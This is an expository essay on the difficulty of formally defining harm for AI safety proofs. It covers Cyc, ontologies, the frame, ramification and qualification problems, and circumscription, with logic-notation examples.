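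Twenty years later, a company called Lucid was selling Cyc to hospitals and banks. According to MIT Technology Review, Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc was meant to return suitable patients with the reasoning behind each choice. In a project on insider trading, Cyc flagged a possible case after processing an organisational chart that showed two people had sat next to each other years earlier. It applied the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

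That rule is a default, since one of the two traders may have been on leave the whole time. The exception matters little here, because an investigator will look into the case before anybody accuses them. In most known uses of Cyc, the system suggested a document, a patient or a suspicious pair of traders, and a person then decided what to do, a step that a safety proof lacks.

Cycorp contrasts Cyc with machine learning, which it says finds correlations instead of causes and cannot explain its results (*Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*, 2021). Cyc's reasoning is easier to trace than a neural network's, but a complete derivation can still be a poor explanation. In Halo, Cycorp's system justified every answer it got right, and the chemists rarely found errors in the justifications. They still gave the system the lowest marks for explanation, because some justifications ran to more than 16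 pages and buried the chemistry under trivial steps. Cycorp later reported progress on this problem.

Davis reasons that Cyc's customers must have been fairly satisfied, since they had paid its bills for 30 years, but adds that this means little without information on how they used it. Liu argues that all the known commercial uses relied on standard expert-system, data-integration and search techniques, and that there is no evidence that Cyc's general knowledge gave Cycorp an advantage over larger competitors. Liu may be right, but Cycorp publishes little about its work for clients, so there is little evidence of what worked.

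### Did Cyc fail?

Most AI researchers seem to think Cyc failed. Davis writes that the field regards it as "a very elaborate failure", and that this opinion is common even among specialists in knowledge representation. He adds that researchers who needed knowledge about the world turned to Wikipedia or to WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, and that very few outside Cycorp used Cyc. Liu also considers Cyc a failure, because after 40 years and repeated forecasts of a breakthrough, it had not become the general intelligence that Lenat promised.

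In *Stanford Magazine*, Lenat accused other researchers of looking for "Maxwell's equation of human thought", a formula short enough to print on a T-shirt. Until somebody found one, he said, entering knowledge by hand was the only way to give a computer common sense. Pratt thought researchers should work on a machine's ability to reason with facts instead of giving it more of them. The 1994 session supports Lenat on one point, because no method of reasoning could have got from hunger to starvation without a premise linking them. Halo supports Pratt, since a hundred times as much knowledge brought no measurable gain.

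After Lenat's death in August 2023, Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued for joining symbolic AI with neural networks, called Cyc a ground-breaking experiment "that never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He also quoted the AI researcher Ken Forbus, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who considered them more expressive than those of any other large knowledge base. Lenat's last paper, which Marcus helped to finish, proposed combining Cyc's kind of reasoning with language models.

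These verdicts are partly about different questions. Cyc clearly failed to reach its 1985 goal of learning on its own. As a business, it survived for four decades, which few AI companies have managed. How much of common sense Cyc covers matters most for judging whether people can axiomatise an everyday concept, but nobody outside the company can say how much that is.

Davis explains that Cyc's coverage is hard to measure because finding what is missing requires a representative list of what ought to be there, and nobody has one for common sense. Checking whether assertions are true is easier, since one can sample a few hundred of them. Cyc also had no specific task to perform, so outsiders could not tell which tests were fair. Outsiders found the system hard to use, too. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran used ResearchCyc, the version for researchers, to improve web searches, and then published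 a study of its usability in 2010. Davis asked whether the fifty levels of microtheories they had found were deliberate, unavoidable or careless, but Cycorp had published nothing that answered the question.

Cycorp released part of its work. OpenCyc, the free version, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts in 2012, but most of the facts only placed things in categories. ResearchCyc had about five million facts. Davis found the number of published examples of Cyc's reasoning "astonishingly small", and Liu found no results for Cyc on public benchmarks. In Simia's obituary *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)*, a fellow builder of knowledge bases regrets that Lenat kept Cyc closed, but accepts that this kept the company running.

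This secrecy weakens any argument that uses Cyc to show that harm can or cannot be formally defined, because there is no public record of the axioms that failed or the hard cases that Cyc handled well. Anyone who publishes a formal definition of harm can avoid this problem by releasing the axioms together with the cases used to test them. They would have to do so anyway, since people have little reason to trust a safety proof whose premises they cannot read.

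### What kind of thing is the colour of an apple?

Other groups developed their ontologies publicly, and several built *upper ontologies*, which cover only the most general categories. Three of the best known are the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) and the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO). All three distinguish objects, such as an apple, from processes, such as its ripening, but they differ on much of the rest.

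SUMO, DOLCE and BFO each classify the redness of a particular apple differently. SUMO divides everything into the physical and the abstract, and counts attributes such as redness as abstract, along with numbers and sets. DOLCE gives qualities their own top-level category. BFO treats the apple's redness as a dependent entity that exists only as long as the apple does, and has no category for abstract objects such as numbers. The three differ partly because their builders had different purposes. DOLCE's builders wanted to capture the categories behind ordinary language and thought, while BFO's wanted to describe reality as the sciences find it.

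Each scheme can work on its own, but combining them is risky. Suppose a team using SUMO writes that abstract things don't begin or end, and a team using BFO writes that an apple's redness begins when the apple ripens. If somebody merges the two theories and equates SUMO's redness with BFO's, the resulting contradiction makes every proof in the merged theory worthless. The same could happen with health if one team treated Ana's health as an abstract attribute that she can have or lack, and another treated it as something in her that can deteriorate. Either treatment would work for a theory of harm, as long as everyone sticks to it.

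The choice of categories sometimes does affect how an ontology can describe harm. DOLCE treats a bronze statue and its bronze as two things in the same place. If a thief melts the statue, the statue is gone but the bronze remains, so it is easy to state what the owner has lost. An ontology that allowed only one object in that place would need another way to describe the loss, such as a change of shape. Otherwise a program might infer that the thief could make up for the damage by returning the metal.

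Open publication also let outsiders look for errors. Researchers ran automated theorem provers on SUMO and found contradictions, which its maintainers then tried to repair. SUMO's developers were careful and experienced, so a few thousand handwritten axioms about harm would probably contain contradictions too. A prover can find some of these, but it can't detect an axiom that is false but consistent with the others, like the one about Lewis acids.

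### Volunteers and specialists

ConceptNet avoided the expense of trained staff. It began with an MIT website where volunteers typed in simple statements, which software turned into links between words or short phrases, such as a link stating that a cup is "used for" drinking coffee. Such a link doesn't specify whether it holds for all cups or only some, so volunteers could add large numbers of them without worrying about exceptions. Researchers mostly used the links as hints for statistical language programs, where an occasional false one does little damage. But the links are too vague for anyone to derive the strict conclusions that a safety proof would need.

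Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs took the opposite approach in *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2017). They wrote about 1,400 logical axioms on how people think about one another's beliefs, goals, plans, memories and emotions. The result resembles the dense theory Hayes had wanted for physics. Many theories of harm would need this vocabulary, because frustrating somebody's goals is one way to harm them. Gordon and Hobbs did not try to define each concept completely, and many of their rules allow exceptions. Their book shows that two people can write a large and detailed theory of everyday psychology, but one would need a test like Halo's to find out whether it gives the right answers on cases they had not considered.

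In a 2015 review, Davis and Marcus counted reasoning about categories and about time among the successes of commonsense reasoning research, but described many other areas as only partly understood or almost untouched. Reasoning about harm involves several of these less understood areas, including other people's minds and the physical effects of actions. It also requires judgements about what is good for someone, which physics and psychology alone cannot settle.

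### Genes

The Gene Ontology is a clear practical success, though a much narrower one. Biologists who ran databases on fruit flies, yeast and mice started it in 1998 because they were describing similar genes in different words. It provides tens of thousands of standard terms for what a gene's product does, which biological process it contributes to and where in the cell it acts. Curators read the research literature and attach the terms to genes, with a code for the type of evidence.

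A program can then draw simple inferences, such as that a gene labelled "double-strand break repair" also counts under the broader term "DNA repair". This makes a common kind of analysis possible. Suppose 200 of an organism's 20,000 genes, or 1 per cent, fall under DNA repair, and an experiment finds 300 genes that become more active after radiation. By chance, about three of those 300 should be repair genes. If there are 30, the cell is probably responding to damaged DNA.

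The analysis still works if some labels are wrong or missing, because it depends on a pattern across hundreds of genes. But one wrong label could invalidate a safety proof, which depends on every case. If a gene has no label for DNA repair, biologists conclude only that nobody has recorded that function for it. Curators have a separate marker for cases where evidence shows that a gene lacks a function.

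The Gene Ontology also avoids the problem that made cups difficult. Its terms have written definitions, but a program usually doesn't have to decide whether a gene meets them, because a trained curator has already decided from published experiments. Curators have time to read the papers and can correct a label years later. An AI system that had to establish ¬Harmful(a) before each action would need a condition it could check itself.

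## Why must a logical theory of action say what does not change?

A system that has to prove ¬Harmful(a) before it acts must reason about what the action leaves unchanged. Opening a door is harmless, roughly, if everyone who was unhurt before is still unhurt after. People take such facts for granted, but a logical theory doesn't imply them unless someone writes axioms that do. The *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without needing a huge number of axioms.

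### A door and a lamp

McCarthy and Hayes identified the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), while developing the *situation calculus*, a notation for reasoning about actions. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so people give it a name, such as s0, and state a few facts about it. A *fluent* is a fact whose truth can change from one situation to another, such as whether a door is open. In slightly simplified notation, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when somebody performs action a in situation s.

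Take a cabinet with a door, and a lamp inside that works from a switch. Four axioms describe the effects of the four possible actions:

```
DoorOpen(result(openDoor, s))
¬DoorOpen(result(closeDoor, s))
LampOn(result(switchOn, s))
¬LampOn(result(switchOff, s))
```

In s0 the door is shut and the lamp is on. Somebody opens the door, which leads to situation s1. The first axiom implies that the door is open in s1. The two axioms about the lamp apply only after somebody uses the switch, so the four axioms do not determine whether LampOn(s1) is true, though most people would assume that the lamp is still on. All four are also true of a cabinet whose lamp goes out when the door opens. Cabinets that sterilise tools with ultraviolet light often have a cut-off switch on the door, because the light burns skin and eyes.

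The obvious remedy is to add a *frame axiom*, which states that a particular action leaves a particular fluent alone:

```
LampOn(s) → LampOn(result(openDoor, s))
```

McCarthy and Hayes needed axioms about what does not change in a proof about a telephone call. They assumed that looking somebody up in the phone book gives the caller the number, and that dialling it starts a conversation if the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home. Both conditions held at the start, but the proof failed because nothing implied that they still held after the caller looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes added both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers and admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc".

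They also calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. For 10 actions and 20 fluents, that is up to 200 statements. If each action changes two fluents, 20 of the 200 pairs are real effects and the other 180 need a frame axiom. The number of frame axioms doubles if fluents that stay false need their own, since the axiom above covers only a lamp that was already on. Adding an eleventh action requires checking all 20 fluents again. McCarthy had wanted to change a program's behaviour by adding a single sentence, and frame axioms made that impossible for actions.

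Frame axioms can also be false. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* that moving an object does not normally change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does.

### Assuming as little change as possible

McCarthy and Hayes briefly suggested borrowing an idea from programming. When a program assigns a new value to one variable, all its other variables keep their old values, so one could describe an action by the assignments it makes. In the 1980s McCarthy tried to get the same result in logic, with one general axiom in place of all the frame axioms:

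```
Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))
```

Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s. Ab(f, a, s) means that f is *abnormal* with respect to action a in s, so f may stop being true. The axiom means that a true fluent stays true after an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

To use the axiom, a program has to establish that a fluent is not abnormal. McCarthy's technique for this, circumscription, considers only the histories with a minimal set of abnormalities, meaning that the axioms allow no history with some of those abnormalities removed and none added. A conclusion follows if it is true in every such history. In the cabinet, no axiom forces an abnormality when somebody opens the door, so the lamp stays on.

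Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this repair on a short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university, and a longer journal version appeared in 1987. It needs four axioms:

```
1. Holds(alive, s0)
2. Holds(loaded, result(load, s))
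3. Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))
```

Call the situations after loading, waiting and shooting s1, s2 and s3. Everybody expects the victim to be dead in s3, but the axioms permit two minimal histories:

| Situation | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | alive | alive |
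| s1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | "alive" during the shooting | "loaded" during the wait |

Working forwards from s0 gives the expected history. By axiom 1, the victim is alive in s0, and by axiom 2, the gun is loaded in s1. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading or the wait, so by axiom 4 the victim is still alive and the gun still loaded in s2. Axiom 3 then implies one abnormality and the victim's death.

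Working backwards gives the other history. If nothing abnormal happens when the trigger is pulled, the victim survives, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in s2. But it was loaded in s1, by axiom 2, and axiom 4 allows this change only if "loaded" was abnormal during the wait. This history also has exactly one abnormality. A history with none is impossible, because axiom 3 forces an abnormality if the gun stays loaded, and axiom 4 forces one if it doesn't. Both histories are therefore minimal, and a program can conclude only what is true in both, which for s3 is little more than that the victim is alive or dead.

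Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics, so circumscription alone was not at fault. They traced the problem to the order in which assumptions are made. People assume normality from the earliest moment onwards, whereas these logics treat early and late abnormalities alike. One proposed repair was to prefer histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun but the wrong one in other cases. If Ana parks her car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, this rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott objected more generally that somebody had to work out the right preference for each problem first, and the logic then merely encoded it.

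A safety check that accepts only what holds in both histories can prove neither that the plan is lethal nor that it is safe, and a careful system would then refuse to act. But Raymond Reiter, a Canadian computer scientist who had invented one of the other logics, thought of default reasoning as choosing one coherent picture of the world and keeping it until new information forced a revision. A program that worked this way could choose the history in which the gun unloads itself and approve the shooting.

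McDermott had enthusiastically supported Hayes's plan to write common sense in logic, and had co-written a textbook around it. But McDermott (1987) reported "mostly negative conclusions" about the plan's progress and prospects. His pessimism was partly premature, because other researchers had a good solution to the technical problem within a few years.

### One axiom for each fluent

The solution replaced the search for minimal histories with a list of possible explanations. If the lamp was off and is now on, somebody must have switched it on, because no other action in the cabinet has that effect. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed this approach for worlds whose actions are fully specified. In 1991 Reiter showed how to combine such explanations with the effect axioms, giving one *successor state axiom* for each fluent F:

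```
F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))
```

The sign ∨ means "or". The formula γ⁺ covers every way in which an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way in which an action can make it false. So F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the lamp:

```
LampOn(result(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOn ∨ (LampOn(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOff)
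```

When a is openDoor and s is s0, the first alternative is false, because opening the door is a different action from switching the lamp on. The second is true, because the lamp was on in s0 and opening the door is also different from switching it off. The lamp is therefore on in s1.

The method also deals with the gun. If it fires a single shot, the axioms are:

```
Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
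Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))
```

Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the first axiom implies that a loaded gun is still loaded after the wait. The second axiom then implies that the victim is dead after the shot. The unexpected history contradicts the first axiom.

With 10 actions and 20 fluents, this method needs 20 successor state axioms. Reiter's scheme also has one axiom per action stating when that action is possible, for a total of 30. Using frame axioms instead would take up to 200 of them, plus the effect axioms. A program can generate the remaining statements, which say that different names stand for different actions. Adding an eleventh action requires one new axiom and changes to the axioms of only the fluents it affects.

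These are ordinary axioms without default rules, which suits a safety proof, but they can still be false. The double arrow is correct only if γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover everything that can change the fluent. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a later paper on the method, calls this the generalised completeness assumption, and gives the example that a wall changes colour if and only if somebody paints or wallpapers it. That example is false, because walls also fade in sunlight and turn yellow in a smoker's flat.

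This assumption changes what happens when an author forgets a cause of injury. Suppose no axiom covers carbon monoxide, and a program is checking whether it is safe to run a petrol generator indoors. With effect axioms alone, it cannot prove that the people in the house will stay unhurt. With a successor state axiom for "unhurt" that covers only falls, cuts and burns, it can prove that they will, even though the generator could poison them. The successor state axiom solves the frame problem by treating its list of ways to get hurt as complete, just as adding "nothing else is harmful" treats a list of harms as complete.

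In lecture slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list other limitations of the basic situation calculus. It cannot represent hidden outside events, two actions at once, or continuous processes such as pushing an object across a room. The lamp axiom is therefore false during a power cut, which is an outside event. Researchers have extended the formalism to cover several of these cases, but they still have to write down what the possible events can do.

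Compact axioms also don't make reasoning fast. To show that the lamp is still on after 50 unrelated actions, a straightforward prover applies the lamp's axiom 50 times, and does the same for every other fluent it needs. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls this the inferential frame problem and says that successor state axioms solve only the representational one.

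### Indirect effects

The *ramification problem* is the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. The ultraviolet cabinet provides a small example. Its cut-off switch guarantees that the lamp is off whenever the door is open:

```
DoorOpen(s) → ¬LampOn(s)
```

Adding this line to the successor state axioms causes a contradiction. If the lamp is on and somebody opens the door, the axiom for the lamp implies that it stays on, but the new line implies that it goes out. The theory would then prove every statement, true or false, so its proofs would be worthless.

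One can repair the lamp's axiom by hand, so that opening the door also switches the lamp off and the switch works only when the door is shut:

```
LampOn(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = switchOn ∧ ¬DoorOpen(s))
                       ∨ (LampOn(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOff ∧ a ≠ openDoor)
```

This is easy for one lamp, but in a large machine somebody would have to trace every chain of cause and effect from every action and write the results into the right axioms. Shanahan's example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too, although no sensible axiom about moving cups mentions spoons.

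Leaving the tracing to a prover raises another difficulty, because a prover can use an implication in both directions, while causation runs in only one. "If the door is open, the lamp is off" is equivalent to "if the lamp is on, the door is shut". Suppose somebody presses the switch while the door is open. A program could combine this equivalence with the original axiom, that pressing the switch turns the lamp on, and infer that pressing the switch shuts the door. To prevent this, the author has to represent which of the two facts controls the other.

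Some early solutions excluded indirect effects. PMON, another logic of action, gave correct results for a broad class of scenarios, but *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* notes that it did not allow actions with indirect effects. A better approach came from a default rule that Reiter had proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a fact was true before an action and we can consistently assume that it is still true, we conclude that it is. After the Yale example, researchers doubted that default rules could solve the frame problem. But in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality instead of Reiter's rule. Reiter's rule became practical once programmers could run it with fast solvers.

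By 2001 the default rule was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in orbit. The program checked whether a manoeuvre was still possible after several parts had failed. Lifschitz explains that its builders chose the default rule because actions had indirect effects. They stated only that flipping a switch changes its position, and general rules about the system's wires and other parts implied the other effects. Under the default rule, anything else stayed as it was.

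Concepts defined by consequences, such as harm, depend heavily on indirect effects. Opening a circuit breaker has the same direct effect, an open breaker, whether it supplies a desk lamp or a patient's ventilator, so a list of harmful direct effects would be of little use. To tell the two cases apart, a program needs rules about what the circuit supplies, what a ventilator does and how long a patient can live without one. The Shuttle's builders could write the corresponding rules because engineers had designed every wire and valve, but there is no comparable design for a hospital and everyone in it.

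### Which facts are relevant?

Shanahan considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and he is right about the problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed. If a theory lists every relevant action and fluent, and every way the actions and the rules of the domain can change those fluents, a few axioms can state what stays the same, and the right conclusions follow. But there is no method for checking whether the lists are complete.

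Philosophers used the name for a broader problem. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. A robot with a small database can check every entry each time it moves. Checking millions of entries would take too long, so most symbolic programs update only the facts expected to change and leave the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast, but a robot using it may overlook the spoon.

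To consider only relevant facts, the robot needs a way to pick them out, and which facts are relevant depends on its task. If it has moved a cup to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. Programmers could write rules for which facts are relevant in each context, but the robot would then need to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot would have to pick out the relevant features of that context using a still broader context.

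Fodor went further and argued that anything a person believes could turn out to be relevant to anything else, so nobody can decide in advance which beliefs are relevant. Fast retrieval does not solve this problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as Shanahan says, but someone first has to think of searching for them together.

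Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A logical theory can handle this easily, with one axiom that covers all the fridgeons. But he argued that "most things don't change" is true only given a sensible choice of predicates, and nobody has stated a general principle for choosing them. Defining harm involves a similar choice. If a theory's only fluents about Ana are that she is alive and uninjured, then in that theory reading her private letters changes nothing about her.

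Shanahan and others reply that this wider problem is different from the original one, which was how to write down non-effects in logic. The philosophers' question isn't about logic or specifically about non-effects. Lormand's encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the philosophers' objections as "merely superficially related" to what had begun as a technical annoyance. Dennett acknowledged that he had borrowed the term but maintained that AI researchers had uncovered a deep problem that generations of philosophers had missed.

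The reply is right that one can solve McCarthy and Hayes's problem without explaining how people judge relevance, and the Shuttle program is an example. But somebody still had to judge relevance when choosing the fluents and listing what can change them. With successor state axioms, the people who write the program do this once, in advance, so the program doesn't have to.

This partly helps a safety proof, because a program that checks a proof needs no sense of relevance and only has to confirm that each step follows from the axioms. Writing the proof is manageable if the setting is small and closed, like a robot arm in a locked cage. In an open setting, the people writing it face Fodor's question themselves. McDermott defended AI programs by pointing out that people overlook things too, which is a fair defence of a robot making tea but not of a theorem about every action.

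## Why can the exceptions to an everyday rule not all be listed?

Reiter's method for the frame problem needs one axiom per action stating when that action is possible. Writing such an axiom is hard even for simple actions because nobody can list all the conditions the action depends on, a difficulty known as the *qualification problem*.

McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, explained it with a rowboat. The simplest rule is that a rowboat can get somebody across a river:

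```
Rowboat(b) → CanCross(b)
```

The rule fails if the boat has no oars. McCarthy's next conditions are that the oars and the rowlocks, which hold the oars in place, are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other:

```
Rowboat(b) ∧ OarsIntact(b) ∧ RowlocksIntact(b) ∧ OarsFit(b) → CanCross(b)
```

The longer rule still fails if the boat has a hole in it. Somebody can add a condition for that, but the boat might also be chained to a post, or the river might be in flood. McCarthy observed that such additions make the rule almost impossible to apply, and that anyone can still think of another requirement.

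Part of the problem is the length of the list. A program would have to establish every condition before it could use the rule, whereas people cross a pond without first checking the boat for ten thousand defects. This would be an obstacle even if a large staff typed in all ten thousand conditions and a computer stored them.

Even with unlimited time and memory, nobody could tell when the list was complete. Records of past crossings would show the common causes of failure, but a rare cause might not have occurred yet. A program that wrote the conditions automatically would solve the problem of length, but nobody could tell whether its list was complete.

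Rules about harm have the same weakness. Giving somebody a glass of water is harmless unless the water is contaminated, or the person cannot swallow safely, or is about to have a general anaesthetic, or has failing kidneys and must limit fluids. A doctor could easily extend the list. (In all these cases it is clear what counts as giving somebody water. Cases that a word's existing use does not settle are a different problem, open texture.)

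People manage without such lists. McCarthy imagined giving a man a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The man suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

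One could add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy considered this cheating, because people understand the puzzle without these additions. He wanted a form of reasoning that would supply the assumptions.

He also rejected the suggestion that a program should treat bridges and sea monsters as merely improbable. He argued that people think of the normal case first and usually never consider the other possibilities, let alone assign them probabilities. This is a good objection to assigning a probability to every possible mishap. But one can estimate how often crossings fail from all causes together, as an insurer would, without naming the causes. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that future crossings resemble past ones.

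### Assuming that there are no other exceptions

McCarthy's solution was circumscription, which the previous section applied to the frame problem. It also works on rules about harm. Let Ab(a) mean that action *a* is abnormal, and write the rule about water with one general condition in place of the long list:

```
GivesWater(a) ∧ ¬Ab(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
```

Suppose a hospital robot could give water to Ana (giveAna) or to Ben (giveBen). Ben is about to have a general anaesthetic, so the knowledge base contains Ab(giveBen). It contains nothing unusual about Ana. In ordinary logic, the robot cannot conclude that giving her water is harmless, because nothing implies ¬Ab(giveAna).

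Circumscription adds the assumption that the only exceptions are those that the known facts require. McCarthy expressed this with a formula, here written for Ab:

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) → Φ(x))
```

The symbol ∀x means "for every x". A stands for the known facts about exceptions, and A(Φ) stands for the same facts with Ab replaced by another condition, Φ. Φ can be any condition. If it fits all these facts, and everything that meets it is an exception, then there are no other exceptions.

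The only known fact about exceptions is Ab(giveBen), so let Φ(x) be "x is giveBen". Then A(Φ) becomes "giveBen is giveBen", and the second part becomes "if x is giveBen, then x is abnormal". Both are true, so the formula implies that every abnormal action is giveBen. Since giveAna is a different action, it is not abnormal, and by the rule about water it is harmless.

Then a nurse records that Ana's kidneys are failing, and the knowledge base gains Ab(giveAna). Replacing Ab with the same Φ turns this new fact into "giveAna is giveBen", which is false, so the formula no longer yields a conclusion. The robot has to withdraw its conclusion that giving Ana water is harmless. It can't conclude that the water would harm her either, because the rule covers only normal cases.

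*Non-monotonic* reasoning allows an earlier conclusion to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Here it worked as intended, but only because the nurse entered the fact in time. Ana's kidneys were already failing when the robot first concluded that the water was harmless. McCarthy acknowledged that such a conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription removes the need to check every possible exception, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete.

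Reiter's default logic, from the same year, puts the assumption into a rule of inference:

```
GivesWater(a) : ¬Harmful(a)  /  ¬Harmful(a)
```

This means that if an action gives somebody water, the program may conclude that the action is harmless, as long as that is consistent with everything else it accepts. The rule doesn't mention abnormality. An exception is anything that implies that the action is harmful, so the knowledge base would need an axiom that water is harmful to patients with failing kidneys. Applying such rules as far as possible gives what Reiter called an *extension*, a set of beliefs that a reasonable program could hold. The same knowledge base may have several extensions, and they may contradict each other.

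Both methods can be too optimistic. Suppose a tank has two relief valves and is safe as long as one of them works. An inspector reports that at least one valve is faulty, Ab(valve1) ∨ Ab(valve2). McCarthy showed for a case of this form that circumscription makes one of the two the only exception, without settling which. It follows that the other valve works and the tank is safe, but the inspector's report is equally true if both valves are faulty. If its rule is that a valve works unless this contradicts something known, default logic also concludes that the tank is safe.

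### When two defaults conflict

A program may also have two rules that both apply and disagree. Suppose Ben, an adult, asks his care robot for a cigarette. One rule is that doing what an adult asks does not normally harm him, and another is that giving somebody tobacco normally does:

```
AskedFor(a) ∧ ¬Ab1(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
GivesTobacco(a) ∧ ¬Ab2(a) → Harmful(a)
```

The action cannot be both harmful and harmless, so it must be an exception to at least one rule. It is harmful if it is an exception only to the rule about requests, and harmless if it is an exception only to the rule about tobacco. Each possibility involves a single abnormality, so circumscription does not favor either, and the robot cannot conclude whether the action is harmful. Default logic produces two extensions, one for each possibility, and a robot that adopts one of them may hand over the cigarette.

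Ranking the two rules would resolve the conflict, and Cyc's builders ranked their default-true assertions for this reason. But neither logic determines the ranking. Somebody has to decide whether Ben's wishes or the health of his lungs matters more, and people disagree about that.

### What happens to a safety proof

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that new axioms never remove a conclusion. McCarthy explains that each step of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier steps, and adding axioms doesn't change that. But new information can overturn a default conclusion such as "this action is safe."

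A default step is also harder to check than an ordinary proof. Checking an ordinary proof requires only the proof itself and the axioms it uses. A default step depends on the absence of any contrary information, so checking it means examining the whole knowledge base. For theories in full predicate logic, no program can determine in every case whether a default is consistent with everything else in the knowledge base.

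An ordinary theorem survives new axioms, but it can still be false. Suppose a theory contains the strict axiom that giving somebody water is never harmful. When the nurse adds that giving Ana water is harmful, the theory becomes contradictory. The old proof that giving her water is harmless remains valid, but every other statement can now be proved too. Default reasoning works better for a robot on a ward, because the robot drops that conclusion when it is told about Ana's kidneys. It is a worse basis for a guarantee issued before the robot starts work, because the guarantee then depends on what people have not yet told the robot.

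One can turn the default conclusion into an ordinary theorem by keeping its assumption as a condition:

```
GivesWater(a) ∧ ¬Ab(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
```

A proof of this form shows the hospital that the action is harmless *if* nothing is abnormal, and somebody must then establish that condition for each patient. This makes the assumption explicit but leaves the qualification problem outside the proof, unsolved. McCarthy called circumscription "a rule of conjecture" and suggested that a cautious program could look for further facts before carrying out a plan.

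### McCarthy's test

If nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, it matters how easily one can add them later. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, proposed testing formal theories this way, calling a theory *elaboration tolerant* to the extent that one can conveniently change it to allow for new facts or circumstances. The best kind of change adds a sentence without altering the existing axioms.

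He used the missionaries and cannibals again. The AI researcher Saul Amarel had represented each stage of the puzzle by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a student can write a program that finds a solution:

```
331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
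```

McCarthy then listed about twenty variants. In one, there is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person and two to carry two. A person understands the new puzzle immediately, but Amarel's three digits have no place for the oars, so somebody would have to redesign the representation. In another, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him, so the number of missionaries is no longer fixed.

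McCarthy's own axioms did better but not well. One of them limits the size of the group that can cross:

```
Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → 0 < Card(group) < 3
```

Card(group) is the number of people in the group, b1 and b2 are the banks, and s is the situation. In one variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water beside the boat. McCarthy had to edit the axiom to exclude Jesus from the count. He called this "education by brain surgery", because it requires knowing exactly how the old axiom was written. Even changing three missionaries to four required a small edit. He wrote that he did not know how to write a theory in the situation calculus that could accommodate most of his variants without such edits. Other researchers later tried newer logics of action on the same variants.

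Successor state axioms support strict proofs, but the test shows that they are awkward to extend. Adding carbon monoxide to the causes of injury means rewriting the axiom for "unhurt". Default rules would need only one added sentence, but they support only provisional conclusions.

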